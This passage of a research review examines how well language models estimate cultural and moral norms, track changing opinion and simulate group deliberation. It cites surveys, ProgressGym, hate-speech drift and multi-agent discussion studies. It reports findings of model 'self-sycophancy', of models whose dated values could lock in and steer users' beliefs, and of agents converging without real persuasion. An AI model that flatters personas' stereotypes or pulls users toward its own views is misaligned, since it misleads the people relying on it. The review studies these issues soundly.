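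To look for knowledge that English prompts might miss, the researchers repeated the questions for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in a language used in each society's survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates spread more widely, though still less than the survey averages. The language itself probably caused some of the extra spread. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages, using each society's own language made the estimated differences between societies more accurate in two models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clean comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference between them, in English or in Arabic.

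About 70% of the survey's respondents in a typical society were students, so models may have scored lower for correctly describing the general population. But students and full samples gave almost identical averages, and when the researchers told GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students, its average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Contested moral questions

Talking, eating and reading the newspaper are matters of etiquette, and models might do better on moral questions that people argue about in public. Ramezani and Xu tested in 2023 whether English-language models captured how countries differ over divorce, homosexuality and similar issues. Eriksson and colleagues cite that work as one of several early studies showing that naming a country in the prompt does not guarantee accurate answers. The models of that time are now several generations old.

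*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models what share of a country's adults would choose each point on a ten-point scale of how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is. As the title indicates, the models represented differences between countries well, but not changes over the years. This would be expected if models learn best about the norms people discuss openly.

However, high scores on such questions warrant the same caution as the invented table. *EvalMORAAL* (2025), for example, tests models on topics that include divorce and euthanasia but also stealing, bribery and wife beating. People nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, and a model that reproduces only this difference can get much of such a list right.

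*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict moral judgements within the United States and across countries. In the first part, 727 Americans rated how moral or immoral the behaviour in 144 short scenarios was, from −4 to 4. Four models' ratings correlated with the American averages at between 0.93 (GPT-3.5) and 0.97 (GPT-5). Half of the scenarios had appeared in earlier studies, so the models might have seen them in training. The researchers had rewritten the other half to change their moral meaning. Correlations for these were slightly lower, between 0.89 and 0.95, so memorisation explains little of the result.

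The second part used 36 questions about family life and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries, with representative samples of at least 1,000 people in each. The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training cutoffs. Each model estimated the average answer to each question in each country, and these estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Meta's Llama 3.3. These figures are not comparable with the 0.23 to 0.33 for everyday norms, because they pool questions as well as countries, which usually makes a correlation higher. Newer models may do better. It is unclear which countries a model will get wrong. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States and Italy and least accurate for Japan and Greece, while Llama was most accurate for India and South Africa.

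Accuracy fell much further when the researchers asked Llama to predict individuals' answers. They gave the model a persona to answer as, which listed a real respondent's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area. The model's answers correlated with those of the 16,000 real respondents at only 0.28, so they explained about 8% of the variation. This may be due more to differences among similar people than to the model. Two religious women of the same age in the same small town can disagree completely about whether mothers should work, so perhaps nobody could predict much more from those seven facts.

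An average also doesn't show how divided people are. Many researchers have tried to measure this by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating the answers as a sample of the population. Dillion and colleagues found that this was generally among the worst methods, because the answers vary much less than people's do. They usually got better results by asking the model directly how widely people's answers would spread, or what share would choose each option. GPT-5's estimates of the spread correlated with the real spread at 0.53, so they partly identified which scenarios divide people. But its stated confidence in its ratings was unrelated to how far they were from the human average, so users couldn't rely on it to tell which ratings to distrust.

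### Predicting what people expect of one another

All these studies compare models with people's judgements of an act. A social norm also depends on what people believe about one another, which is why the two towns could have identical opinions and opposite customs. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models can predict how much support people think climate action has. Such beliefs are often wrong, so a model may be able to predict a population's misperceptions as well as its opinions, at least on a subject that researchers and journalists write about as much as the climate.

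Models seem to be worse at predicting what people do when someone breaks a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), most of the closed commercial models rated the appropriateness of behaviour much as people did. But models in general expected more punishment and intervention than people, who preferred restraint. Open models overestimated how angry and disgusted observers would be, and closed ones overestimated their contempt when the offender was a stranger or a distant acquaintance. This may be another effect of what people write down, since they have more reason to write about someone who made a scene over a phone call at dinner than about a family that let it pass.

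## What happens when moral opinion changes after the text was written

A model's training text stops at some date, but people go on changing their answers to moral questions. Sometimes a person answers differently only because they were tired or could have gone either way. Sometimes they have thought about the question and changed their mind. Occasionally a whole society changes its view, as many have on unmarried couples living together. A model meant to describe what people think now should ignore the first kind of change and reflect the other two, but in practice the kinds are hard to tell apart.

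### Two weeks of choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinks per day before the diagnosis. Each of the five sessions had 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognize them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

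On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. People who took more facts into account were less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were too, to a smaller extent, so inconsistency is not just a sign of carelessness.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. Weights from sessions further apart in time agreed less about new pairs of patients, though the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12). About 150 people were unstable in both their answers and their weights. Small neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the 147 who were stable in both. For the unstable group, a network trained on one session also tended to get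 worse as more questions went by.

Choices alone often can't show why someone switched. Suppose nobody's view changes, but each person picks patient A with 90% probability each time. Then 18% of people (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) will give different answers in two sessions. The result would be the same if everyone answered without error and 18% had changed their minds. A third session helps separate these cases. If the switches are random, half of the people who switched will return to their first answer, whatever the probability of picking A. People who changed their minds will mostly keep their new answer.

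However, a lasting change can be arbitrary too. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer and fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a model should learn from their later choices. Or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case it should learn from their earlier ones. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more sessions wouldn't show which is right. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

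The participants were laypeople, and the study lasted only about two weeks. People may well change their answers more over several years. But these changes affect a group's average less, because random switches largely cancel out. In the example, 18% of people switch between two sessions, but the share choosing patient A stays at about 90%.

### Why some moral opinions gain ground

A society's average opinion moves only if more people switch in one direction than in the other. Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova and their co-authors explain the direction by the kinds of argument that support each side. In their "moral argument theory", they assume that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. The side with better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty should therefore gain support.

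Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set this out as a model in which people now and then hear an argument from someone picked at random. A conservative who hears the opposing case switches with probability *s*. So does a liberal who hears the case for the better-supported view. But a liberal who already holds that view and hears the case against it switches only with probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the view's advantage. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the better-supported view, and *m* its share in the whole population. If everyone hears one argument, the shares change by

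liberals: *s*[*m*(1 − *l*) − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *m*)]

conservatives: *s*(*m* − *c*)

As an invented example, suppose half of each group holds the view, *s* is 10% and *a* is 0.6. Out of 1,000 liberals, 250 oppose the view and hear from a supporter, and 25 of them switch. Another 250 support it and hear from an opponent, but only 10 of them switch. Support among liberals rises from 50% to 51.5%. Among 1,000 conservatives, 25 switch each way, so support stays at 50%. In the next round, conservatives hear from supporters slightly more often because more liberals now hold the view, and support among conservatives starts to rise too.

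To measure a view's advantage, the researchers ask people which kinds of argument could support it and which could support the opposite view. The advantage is the view's score for the widely accepted kinds of argument minus the opposite view's score for those kinds, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

Strimling's group published its main American test in 2019, using 74 issues from a survey that has run since 1972. *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020), a master's thesis that Strimling co-supervised, summarizes the results. Opinion moved towards the liberal position on 58 of the 74 issues, and the liberal position had the better harm and fairness arguments on 64 of the 74. The size of this advantage explained half of the variation in how opinion changed. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, opinion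 on same-sex marriage changed quickly because supporters appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity, while opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have strong arguments. Souza found the same general pattern on 24 issues in Brazil.

The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation between a view's advantage and its change in popularity was 0.63, so the advantage explained about 40% of the variation. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The odds of accepting it nearly doubled each decade, which would take a society from 30% acceptance to about 45% in ten years.

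But the theory's predictions were wrong on some issues. Support for equal rights for immigrants fell, even though that position had one of the largest advantages in arguments. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly in the 35 societies with data, although the arguments favour rejecting it.

Simply expecting past trends to continue, without knowing anything about the arguments, might also predict changes in opinion about as well. On 25 issues that surveys had covered at least three times, the change in the earlier period correlated at 0.66 with the change in the later one. The comparison is rough, though, because the results are for different sets of issues.

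It is also unclear how far arguments cause the changes. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes a study by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people often use harm arguments strategically when they debate abortion, sex work or rules about clothing. If people pick a side and then look for harm arguments to support it, a view may seem to have better arguments because it is becoming more popular. But liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments support which view. That is hard to explain if everyone just claims the best arguments for their own side.

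Experiments on whether these arguments persuade people have had mixed results, though Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, report support for the theory from 375 people and nine issues. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, found in two large American surveys that the link between frequent political discussion and liberal moral opinions differed between liberals and conservatives. The theory allows for such a difference, but people with strong opinions may simply discuss politics more.

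### What old text might reveal about later opinion

If arguments do push opinion in a particular direction, and people write those arguments down, old text may help predict how opinion will change. Suppose that in a collection of text from 1990, 75% of writers who mention same-sex marriage oppose it. By the mixture formula, a model trained on this text will estimate that most people oppose it, which is correct for 1990. But the text also contains supporters' arguments about equal treatment and opponents' arguments about tradition and God. A model that had learned how such disputes usually develop could predict that support will grow, even though no text in the collection reports it growing.

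The studies of moral argument theory don't show that this would work, because the researchers asked people in recent years which arguments support which views, after most of the change had already happened. Strimling and colleagues assume that the answers would have been much the same decades earlier, but they concede that nobody has tested this directly. To test it, someone would have to rate the arguments in the old text without knowing how the dispute turned out.

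Even a correct theory of this kind would predict the direction and relative speed of change, not the year in which a majority changes sides. Near a tipping point, visible behaviour can change much faster than private opinion. Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that for opinion to move, "you also need to make sure that the questions are being discussed". Text from a society that censors a subject, or considers it unmentionable, may contain too few arguments for a model to learn from.

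A view can gain support without being right. The fall in support for immigrants' rights and the rise in acceptance of homosexuality were both changes in moral opinion, and a good forecast would have included them.

### Models trained on old text

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) tried to recover past moral views by training a model on text from different periods. They started with a modern program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and trained it further on one collection of text at a time, including books from the 16th and 17th, the 18th and the 19th centuries, and news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09. They scored an act by measuring whether a question such as "Should I lie?" was more similar to "Yes, you should" or to "No, you should not", and averaging the result over ten ways of asking.

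Some of the shifts look plausible. Becoming a good parent was among the top three acts in the news of 1987 and 1996–97, but by 2008–09 going to work and going to school had overtaken it. Other results are absurd. Killing time ranked as the best act in the news of 2008–09, as did divorcing a rich wife in books from the 18th century. In books from the 16th and 17th centuries, torturing a friend ranked as the third-best of more than 120 acts.

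The method's scores seem to depend partly on pleasant words. The original program gave "harm people" a negative score but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" a positive one. Newspapers and books also differ in subject and style as well as date. Some of the acts never appeared in the old text, so their scores must have come from related words or from what the program had learned earlier from modern text. The Moral Choice Machine shows that verdicts change with the training text, but not that the new verdicts match the views of the people who wrote it.

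Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, used much larger models. They took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and, for each century from the 13th to the 21st, further trained a separate copy of each size on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stood in for people of the past. They described each model's values with 19 scores, based on its answers to moral dilemmas and questions about its outlook.

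They then set other models two tasks. In the first, a model learns from the answers of each century's stand-in and must match that century's values. In the second, it gets the same information but scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. The best total was 7.0 out of 8 on the first task and 31.7 out of 45 on the second.

One forecasting method continued the trend of the last two centuries in a straight line, and another fitted a curve through the last three. The straight line always did worse than at least one of the alternatives, the curve or no forecast. A method that made no forecast and kept matching the current century scored best at predicting later values. Qiu and colleagues used only the smaller models in these tests and call the results exploratory.

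A more basic problem, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the stand-ins have a limited ability to reflect historical values. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and the researchers had another language model clean up the old documents and translate them into modern English. The 13th-century model's answer to a question about God and the king, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by ...", sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval subject. If the stand-ins for the nine centuries hardly differ, a model can score well on both tasks without changing.

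They also point out that moral change often depends on new concepts, which trends in old answers don't contain. For example, extending the trend in 18th-century answers about masters and servants wouldn't produce the idea of sexual harassment.

In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues infer moral views from word associations rather than asking a model for verdicts. Their system estimates which words people in a given decade would have associated with a term such as "smoking", then calculates how many of those words are moral and whether the moral ones are positive or negative. They applied it to about 400 million words of American English from the 1850s to the 2000s. Its estimates correlated at about 0.67 with word associations collected from people between 2011 and 2018.

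No such data exist for earlier decades, so the historical checks are indirect. For example, the term "Axis" became much more morally charged in the 1940s, as one would expect. This is better evidence that text preserves traces of moral change than the Moral Choice Machine's rankings are. But it measures how strongly people associated a subject with good or bad, not which acts they would have allowed.

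A cleaner test of foresight would use a model trained from scratch only on text from before, say, 1960, so that its training data contained nothing about what happened next. Researchers could ask it what people thought of divorce and where opinion was heading, then compare its answers with surveys from the following decades.

### When models slow the change they should follow

Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym because they worry that language models could cause value lock-in, where the values of one period stay in place. They consider this worse than outdated answers. A model learns the values in its training text and repeats them to its users. Studies have found that talking to a model that favors one view can change what users believe, and users' writing and ratings then help train the next model. If such models had been widely used in a society where most people accepted slavery, they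 might have helped keep it acceptable.

The strength of the effect depends on how much people listen to models and how far the models lag behind. In an invented example, acceptance of some act starts at 50%, and arguments between people raise it by 2 percentage points a year. Each year, acceptance also moves a tenth of the way towards the level reflected in the model's answers.

| How current the model is | What happens to acceptance |
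|---|---|
| Never updated | Stalls at 70% |
| Ten years behind | Rises by 1 point a year |
| One year behind | Rises by 1.8 points a year |
| No influence on people | Rises by 2 points a year |

If the model is never updated, the gap eventually reaches 20 points, and a tenth of that cancels the 2-point yearly rise. If the model stays *n* years behind and acceptance rises by *v* points a year, the gap is *nv* points. The yearly rise then settles at *v* = 2 − 0.1*nv*, so *v* = 2 ÷ (1 + 0.1*n*).

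So regular retraining keeps change from stalling in this example, but a ten-year lag still halves its speed. Even a new model could lag that much, because much of its training text is old. The example also assumes that models only pull people toward older views. If moral argument theory is right, a model could speed up change by giving people good arguments they would not have heard from their friends.

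The third task in ProgressGym simulates this loop. In each round, the stand-in for humans learns first from the next century's answers and then from the AI model's answers. The score measures how close the stand-in comes to the values that later centuries held. The best result was 39.0 out of 45, for a method that used the curve forecast, but a method that only kept up with each century reached 38.6. Every AI model in the published results received updates, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage a model without updates would do. It also treats people as if they learned from a chatbot the way a language model learns from training data. People can ignore a chatbot, and they also learn from families, churches and newspapers.

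The score also counts closeness to later values as progress, whatever those values are. Qiu and colleagues see this as a way to stay neutral about the direction of moral change. But if a society became crueller, the score would count that as progress too, and a model whose values did not shift with it would lose points.

### Do updates refresh a model's judgements or only its facts?

Retraining and web search, the usual answers to worries about lock-in, may update what a model knows about public opinion without changing the verdicts it gives.

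If a model retrieves a new survey in which 70% of people accept an act that most people used to condemn, it can report that figure, but the judgment it gives of the act comes from training and may not change. Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept leanings from pre-training through tens of thousands of preference comparisons, so an old judgment might persist through a good deal of new data. The developer may also want it to persist, since a model that changed its view of cruelty after every poll would give poor advice.

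A direct test would ask successive versions of a model both what most people think and what is wrong, and compare the answers with surveys from the same years. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ran a related test on hate speech. It had 20 models classify Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not, and compared the answers with human labels. Most models scored lower on hateful posts from later years, although their training data, where the dates are known, ran to 2021 or later. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was trained on data up to October 2023, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

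Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words, which are more common in their training data. "Gammon", for example, used to mean just ham but is now also a political insult in Britain. If they are right, adding recent text is not enough to bring a model's judgements up to date.

The score may have dropped mainly because hateful posts were rarer in the 2022 data. It combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of its flagged posts that are actually hateful. When hateful posts become rarer, more of the flagged posts are harmless, so the score falls even if the model is as good as before. One small model in the study never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it called everything harmless. Its scores on harmless posts imply that about half of the posts from 2017 were hateful, but only about 30% of those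 from 2022. With these shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. That is a much smaller decline than the fall in its score from 0.76 to 0.60 suggests, and it doesn't look like a failure to recognize newer kinds of hate.

The study's second experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newer expression that left the meaning unchanged. GPT-4o changed its verdict on about 9% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Newer models may do better, but a model can evidently have the right standard and still misapply it because it misreads a new word. A survey of its moral opinions in familiar language would not reveal this problem.

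## Whether simulated discussion changes judgements the way real discussion does

The obvious way to make a language model reproduce the effects of discussion is to let several copies of it talk to one another. Researchers usually give each copy, called an agent, a persona. They show it the conversation so far when its turn comes, and ask for its opinion before and after the discussion. A transcript that reads like a sensible public meeting, as many do, doesn't show that the agents changed their answers because of one another.

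### Taking the other speakers away

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this by running the same discussions with and without the other speakers. They used 640 Korean personas and eight policy questions, such as whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. None of the questions asked for a moral verdict in the narrow sense. In each discussion, six agents, three on each side, spoke once per round for three rounds. Before the discussion and after every round, the researchers asked each agent which side it was closer to and kept the answers from the group. They tested six models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the models might do better with it on.

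The agents changed sides almost as often when they couldn't see what the others said as when they could. In the discussions, between 41% and 50% of them changed sides, depending on the model. In the comparison condition, which the researchers call a sealed monologue, each agent could see only its own earlier contributions, and between 39% and 44% changed sides. For five of the six models, the average number of agents on each side at the end differed between the two conditions by no more than half an agent out of six. With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, for example, an average of 5.7 out of six agents ended up putting the environment before economic growth in both conditions.

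The other speakers had some effect. A group's outcome differed more between the discussion and the monologue than between two runs of the monologue, by 0.2 to 0.6 agents depending on the model. With GPT-6-sol, the effect was largest on the question about penalties, the only one on which its personas were initially fairly evenly divided. But these effects largely cancelled out across groups.

Asking the agents the same question again, without letting them speak, changed far fewer answers, and the groups stayed close to an even split. So most of the movement seems to come from agents reading their own arguments. The movement also tends to go in a fixed direction. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended in similar positions whether they started unanimous for one side, evenly split, or unanimous for the other. With the smaller GPT-6-luna, groups of six agents who all preferred a better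 school curriculum at the start all preferred more support for childcare by the end. Human groups that lean one way usually stay on that side or move further towards it, as the liberals of Boulder and the conservatives of Colorado Springs did.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) offers an explanation. It finds that agents from some model families are pulled towards an anchor that differs from their starting opinion, so a group can end up outside the range of its members' starting opinions. Human groups can do this too, as when the mock juries awarded more than any juror had first proposed. But the jurors had heard one another's arguments, while Jang and colleagues' agents mostly reached the same opinions even without hearing anyone else's.

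How often agents changed sides also depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers added one line to the first-round instructions telling each agent which side it supported, the share of agents who changed sides fell from about half to between 0% and 27%.

None of this is apparent from the transcripts. Two other models rated the quality of the contributions, and the monologues scored slightly higher than the discussions for how well the agents justified their views (2.15 compared with 1.95 out of 3). Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as high on nearly every measure as groups in which agents did. The ratings are rough, since two human raters often disagreed about the same contributions, but they give no reason to take a thoughtful transcript as evidence that the agents considered each other's arguments.

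### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

Jang and colleagues then compared simulated discussion with the 2017 Shin-Kori poll, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The panel answered surveys before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session.

For each model, the researchers built 498 agents, each based on a real respondent to the first survey. Each agent received that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's arguments, answered again, and then discussed it in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

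| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

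The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it (a tiny one for GPT-4.1-mini). A forecast of no change over the three-day session would have missed the final share by 0.1 points, whereas the simulated discussions missed it by 10 to 29 points. But where two groups of real respondents had differed by more than five points at the start, the agents correctly reproduced which group was more in favour in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons.

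The panel's steady percentage leaves out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Counting everyone, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The discussion and information helped many people decide, but these people split in much the same proportions as those who had already decided. When the agents could also answer "undecided", between 11% and 67% of them did so at first, depending on the model, and up to 27% still did after the discussion.

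The mismatch may be partly because the panel had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators, while the agents just read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. But this difference can't explain why discussions and monologues again gave similar results, since the agents read the same summaries in both.

When asked directly, without a persona, all six models also correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming. They were recalling a published result, not forecasting it. The researchers repeated the simulation with an invented name for the plant in case this recall was interfering, but no model came more than two points closer to the panel and three moved further away. When the researchers told the agents what the real respondents had answered in the first survey, the final shares moved closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the side they were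 given.

### The same argument under four labels

To find out how agents treat what others say, Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent a single argument against its current position. They varied only the label, which presented the argument as something the agent had said earlier, as an expert's, as another participant's, or without a source.

With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument appeared to be their own, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it came from an expert, and only 18% when it came from another participant. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. In five of the six, a participant also persuaded fewer agents than an expert did. (Claude Haiku 5.5 was the exception.)

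People also consider who is speaking, and can reasonably trust an expert more than a stranger, but it is hard to see why naming an expert should make an argument much less persuasive than giving no source. The agents may have been trying to stay consistent instead of judging the argument. An unattributed argument for halting construction may look like something the agent has just said, or like part of its instructions, so it answers "halt". An argument attributed to someone else is easier to treat as another person's opinion.

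The test shows that the label can outweigh the content, but not that the agents discount their peers more than people do, because no human volunteers took it. In human discussions, the content seems to matter a good deal. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) criticizes mathematical models of opinion change for overlooking how the quality of a discussion relates to changes in opinion.

Some results seem to conflict with this. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) let agents talk for 20 rounds and estimated that they were highly open to one another's opinions, with average susceptibility above 80%. Such estimates come from fitting an equation to the agents' successive opinions, so agents who are all drifting towards the same answer anyway may appear to be persuading one another. Jang and colleagues' result is more informative here because the sealed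 monologue distinguishes persuasion from this kind of drift.

### Personas that read about politics

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) created a persona for each of the 526 participants in America in One Room, a weekend event where voters from both parties discussed national policy. They based each persona on 13 facts about the participant, such as party, age, race, education and state. The model answered a set of questions as each persona, then answered them again after reading balanced briefing material, without seeing its earlier answers.

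The five most revealing questions were about supporters of the opposing party ("those people"), such as whether they were thinking clearly. The table shows the average change in hostility on a 0 to 10 scale.

| | Change in hostility | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| People at the event | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Opposite direction |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | About 5 times as large |
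| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | About 6.5 times as large |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | About 7 times as large |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Almost no change |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents, so the result does not look like a bias against one party. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini ran with the full set of personas. The other models ran with 100, so their results are less firm.

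The comparison is not quite fair, as Wali and Tayyab acknowledge. The people had spent a weekend with political opponents and experts, while the personas had only read a briefing. Meeting a friendly opponent may well have reduced hostility more than reading about tax policy could. Nobody knows how people who had only read the briefing would have answered, and their hostility might not have fallen.

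In another experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles about the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Given these articles, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the change in people after a weekend. Almost any text placed before the question apparently changes the answer, which makes the other results harder to interpret.

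Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostile answers, which seems right. But if an irrelevant text lowers hostility by 0.75 points, then relative to that baseline the political briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by only 0.61 in Gemini. More than half of Gemini's apparent response to the arguments may therefore have been unrelated to them.

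Wali and Tayyab argue that a model answers according to its stereotype of the persona instead of working out how such a person would respond to the information, which they call "self-sycophancy". In support, they found that the answers depended on which party a question named. After the same briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became 0.24 points more hostile to the other party and 1.09 points less hostile to their own. Gemini's became 0.34 points less hostile to the other party and 0.42 points more hostile to their own. A stereotype could explain GPT-5.1's answers, but Gemini's are harder to explain this way, since a loyal partisan should not turn against their own side. Wali and Tayyab nevertheless describe Gemini as favouring its own party, so their account is at best incomplete.

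They also showed personas the responses of other personas, which is closer to what happened at the event. This brought GPT-5.1 closer to people, reducing its increase in hostility from 0.50 to 0.17 points. It took Gemini much further away, increasing its change from 6.5 times the human one to 18 times, which is nearly four points on a ten-point scale.

### The same moral shift for different reasons

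The most direct evidence about moral judgement comes from the 2025 study in which Keshmirian and colleagues looked for the utilitarian shift in groups of models. They tested six models, five with downloadable weights and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each model first rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Two or three copies of the model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, after which each gave a private rating.

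All six models rated such acts as more acceptable in groups when the dilemma was "personal", meaning that someone has to harm another person directly, for example by pushing them to their death to save five others. (GPT-4.1 showed this only in groups of three.) Across models, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly for "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

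This resembles the shift that some studies have found in people, but the groups were very different. The copies had no personas and started from nearly the same view, so a member in the middle had little disagreement to mediate. The reasons for the shift also seem to differ. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* found that human groups pay more attention to consequences without caring less about norms. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that some models instead became less sensitive to norms in groups, while others became more impartial, giving strangers' interests more weight relative to those of people close to the decision-maker. GPT-4.1, for example, became more willing to break a rule when the benefits exceeded the harm.

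These explanations are less certain than the shift. The article reports that groups became more impartial overall, but its table shows no significant increase for any single model and significant decreases for three. When the researchers pooled all the models, support for acting rose only in dilemmas where the act both did the most good and followed the norm. They take this as a sign of greater attention to consequences, as in people. But in the CNI model, support in that kind of dilemma also rises if a group cares more about norms or becomes less reluctant to act, so this result alone can't identify the cause.

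If the reasons do differ, a model that matches people on familiar dilemmas can still be wrong about new ones. Take the invented CNI example again, and suppose that discussion makes people care more about consequences, while it makes a model care less about norms. Support for breaking a norm then changes as follows:

| | Before discussion | People after discussion | Model after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
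| Benefits greater than harm | 51% | 65% | 65% |
| Benefits smaller than harm | 21% | 15% | 35% |

A researcher who tested only the first kind of dilemma would conclude that the model predicts the effect of discussion perfectly. If a hospital then used the model to predict how discussion would change an ethics committee's support for breaking a patient's confidence for a small benefit, the model would predict a rise when support would fall. More tests of the first kind would not reveal this problem, so researchers have to choose cases in which the rival explanations predict different answers.

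The same gap appears outside moral dilemmas. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in cooperation games and found that similar group behaviour did not mean that individual agents behaved like individual people.

### Groups that start out too similar

Conversation can bring people's views together only if those views differ to begin with. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) compared groups of five agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, including climate policy, health care and begging. The agents had no personas. They rated a list of considerations and ranked some policies before and after two rounds of discussion, as the real participants had done. A third of the 1,980 runs had no discussion, for comparison.

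The agents' contributions were about as respectful and well argued as people's, but their views were far too alike. Flechtner measured the average distance between two group members' answers. Discussion brought people slightly closer together, reducing this distance from 18.8 to 17.6 over the assembly. Agents moved slightly further apart, from about 6.5 to between 6.8 and 6.9, but remained much more alike than people.

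Flechtner also used an index of how well people's reasons fit their conclusions. For each pair of participants, it compares how closely they agree on the considerations with how closely they agree on the ranking of policies. Two people who disagree about a ban on begging can still score well if they disagree about the reasons to a similar extent. The index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies, but by only 0.03 in groups of agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The agents' scores rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on some ethically contested topics, including begging.

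A pilot experiment gave the agents personas based on real participants' values. This made them more varied than people, with an average distance of 27.7, but the index did not improve. Agreement among the personas rose only on considerations, whereas in human assemblies it had risen more on policies than on considerations. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it is a weak basis for a general claim, but it suggests that assigning different opinions to agents does not by itself make them respond to disagreement as people do.

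Other studies find that agents agree too readily. *DEBATE* (2025) recorded conversations among 2,788 people in 697 groups of four, along with their private opinions before and after. Agents playing these people converged more than the people had, although training the models on human conversations brought them closer to the human results. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar problem on questions with a correct answer. This does not really contradict Flechtner's finding that agents drifted apart, because Flechtner's agents differed little to begin with, whereas those in *DEBATE* started with different people's opinions and gave them up too easily.

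In either case, a simulation would probably show less disagreement after a discussion than actually remains, and could show a consensus that the real group never reached.

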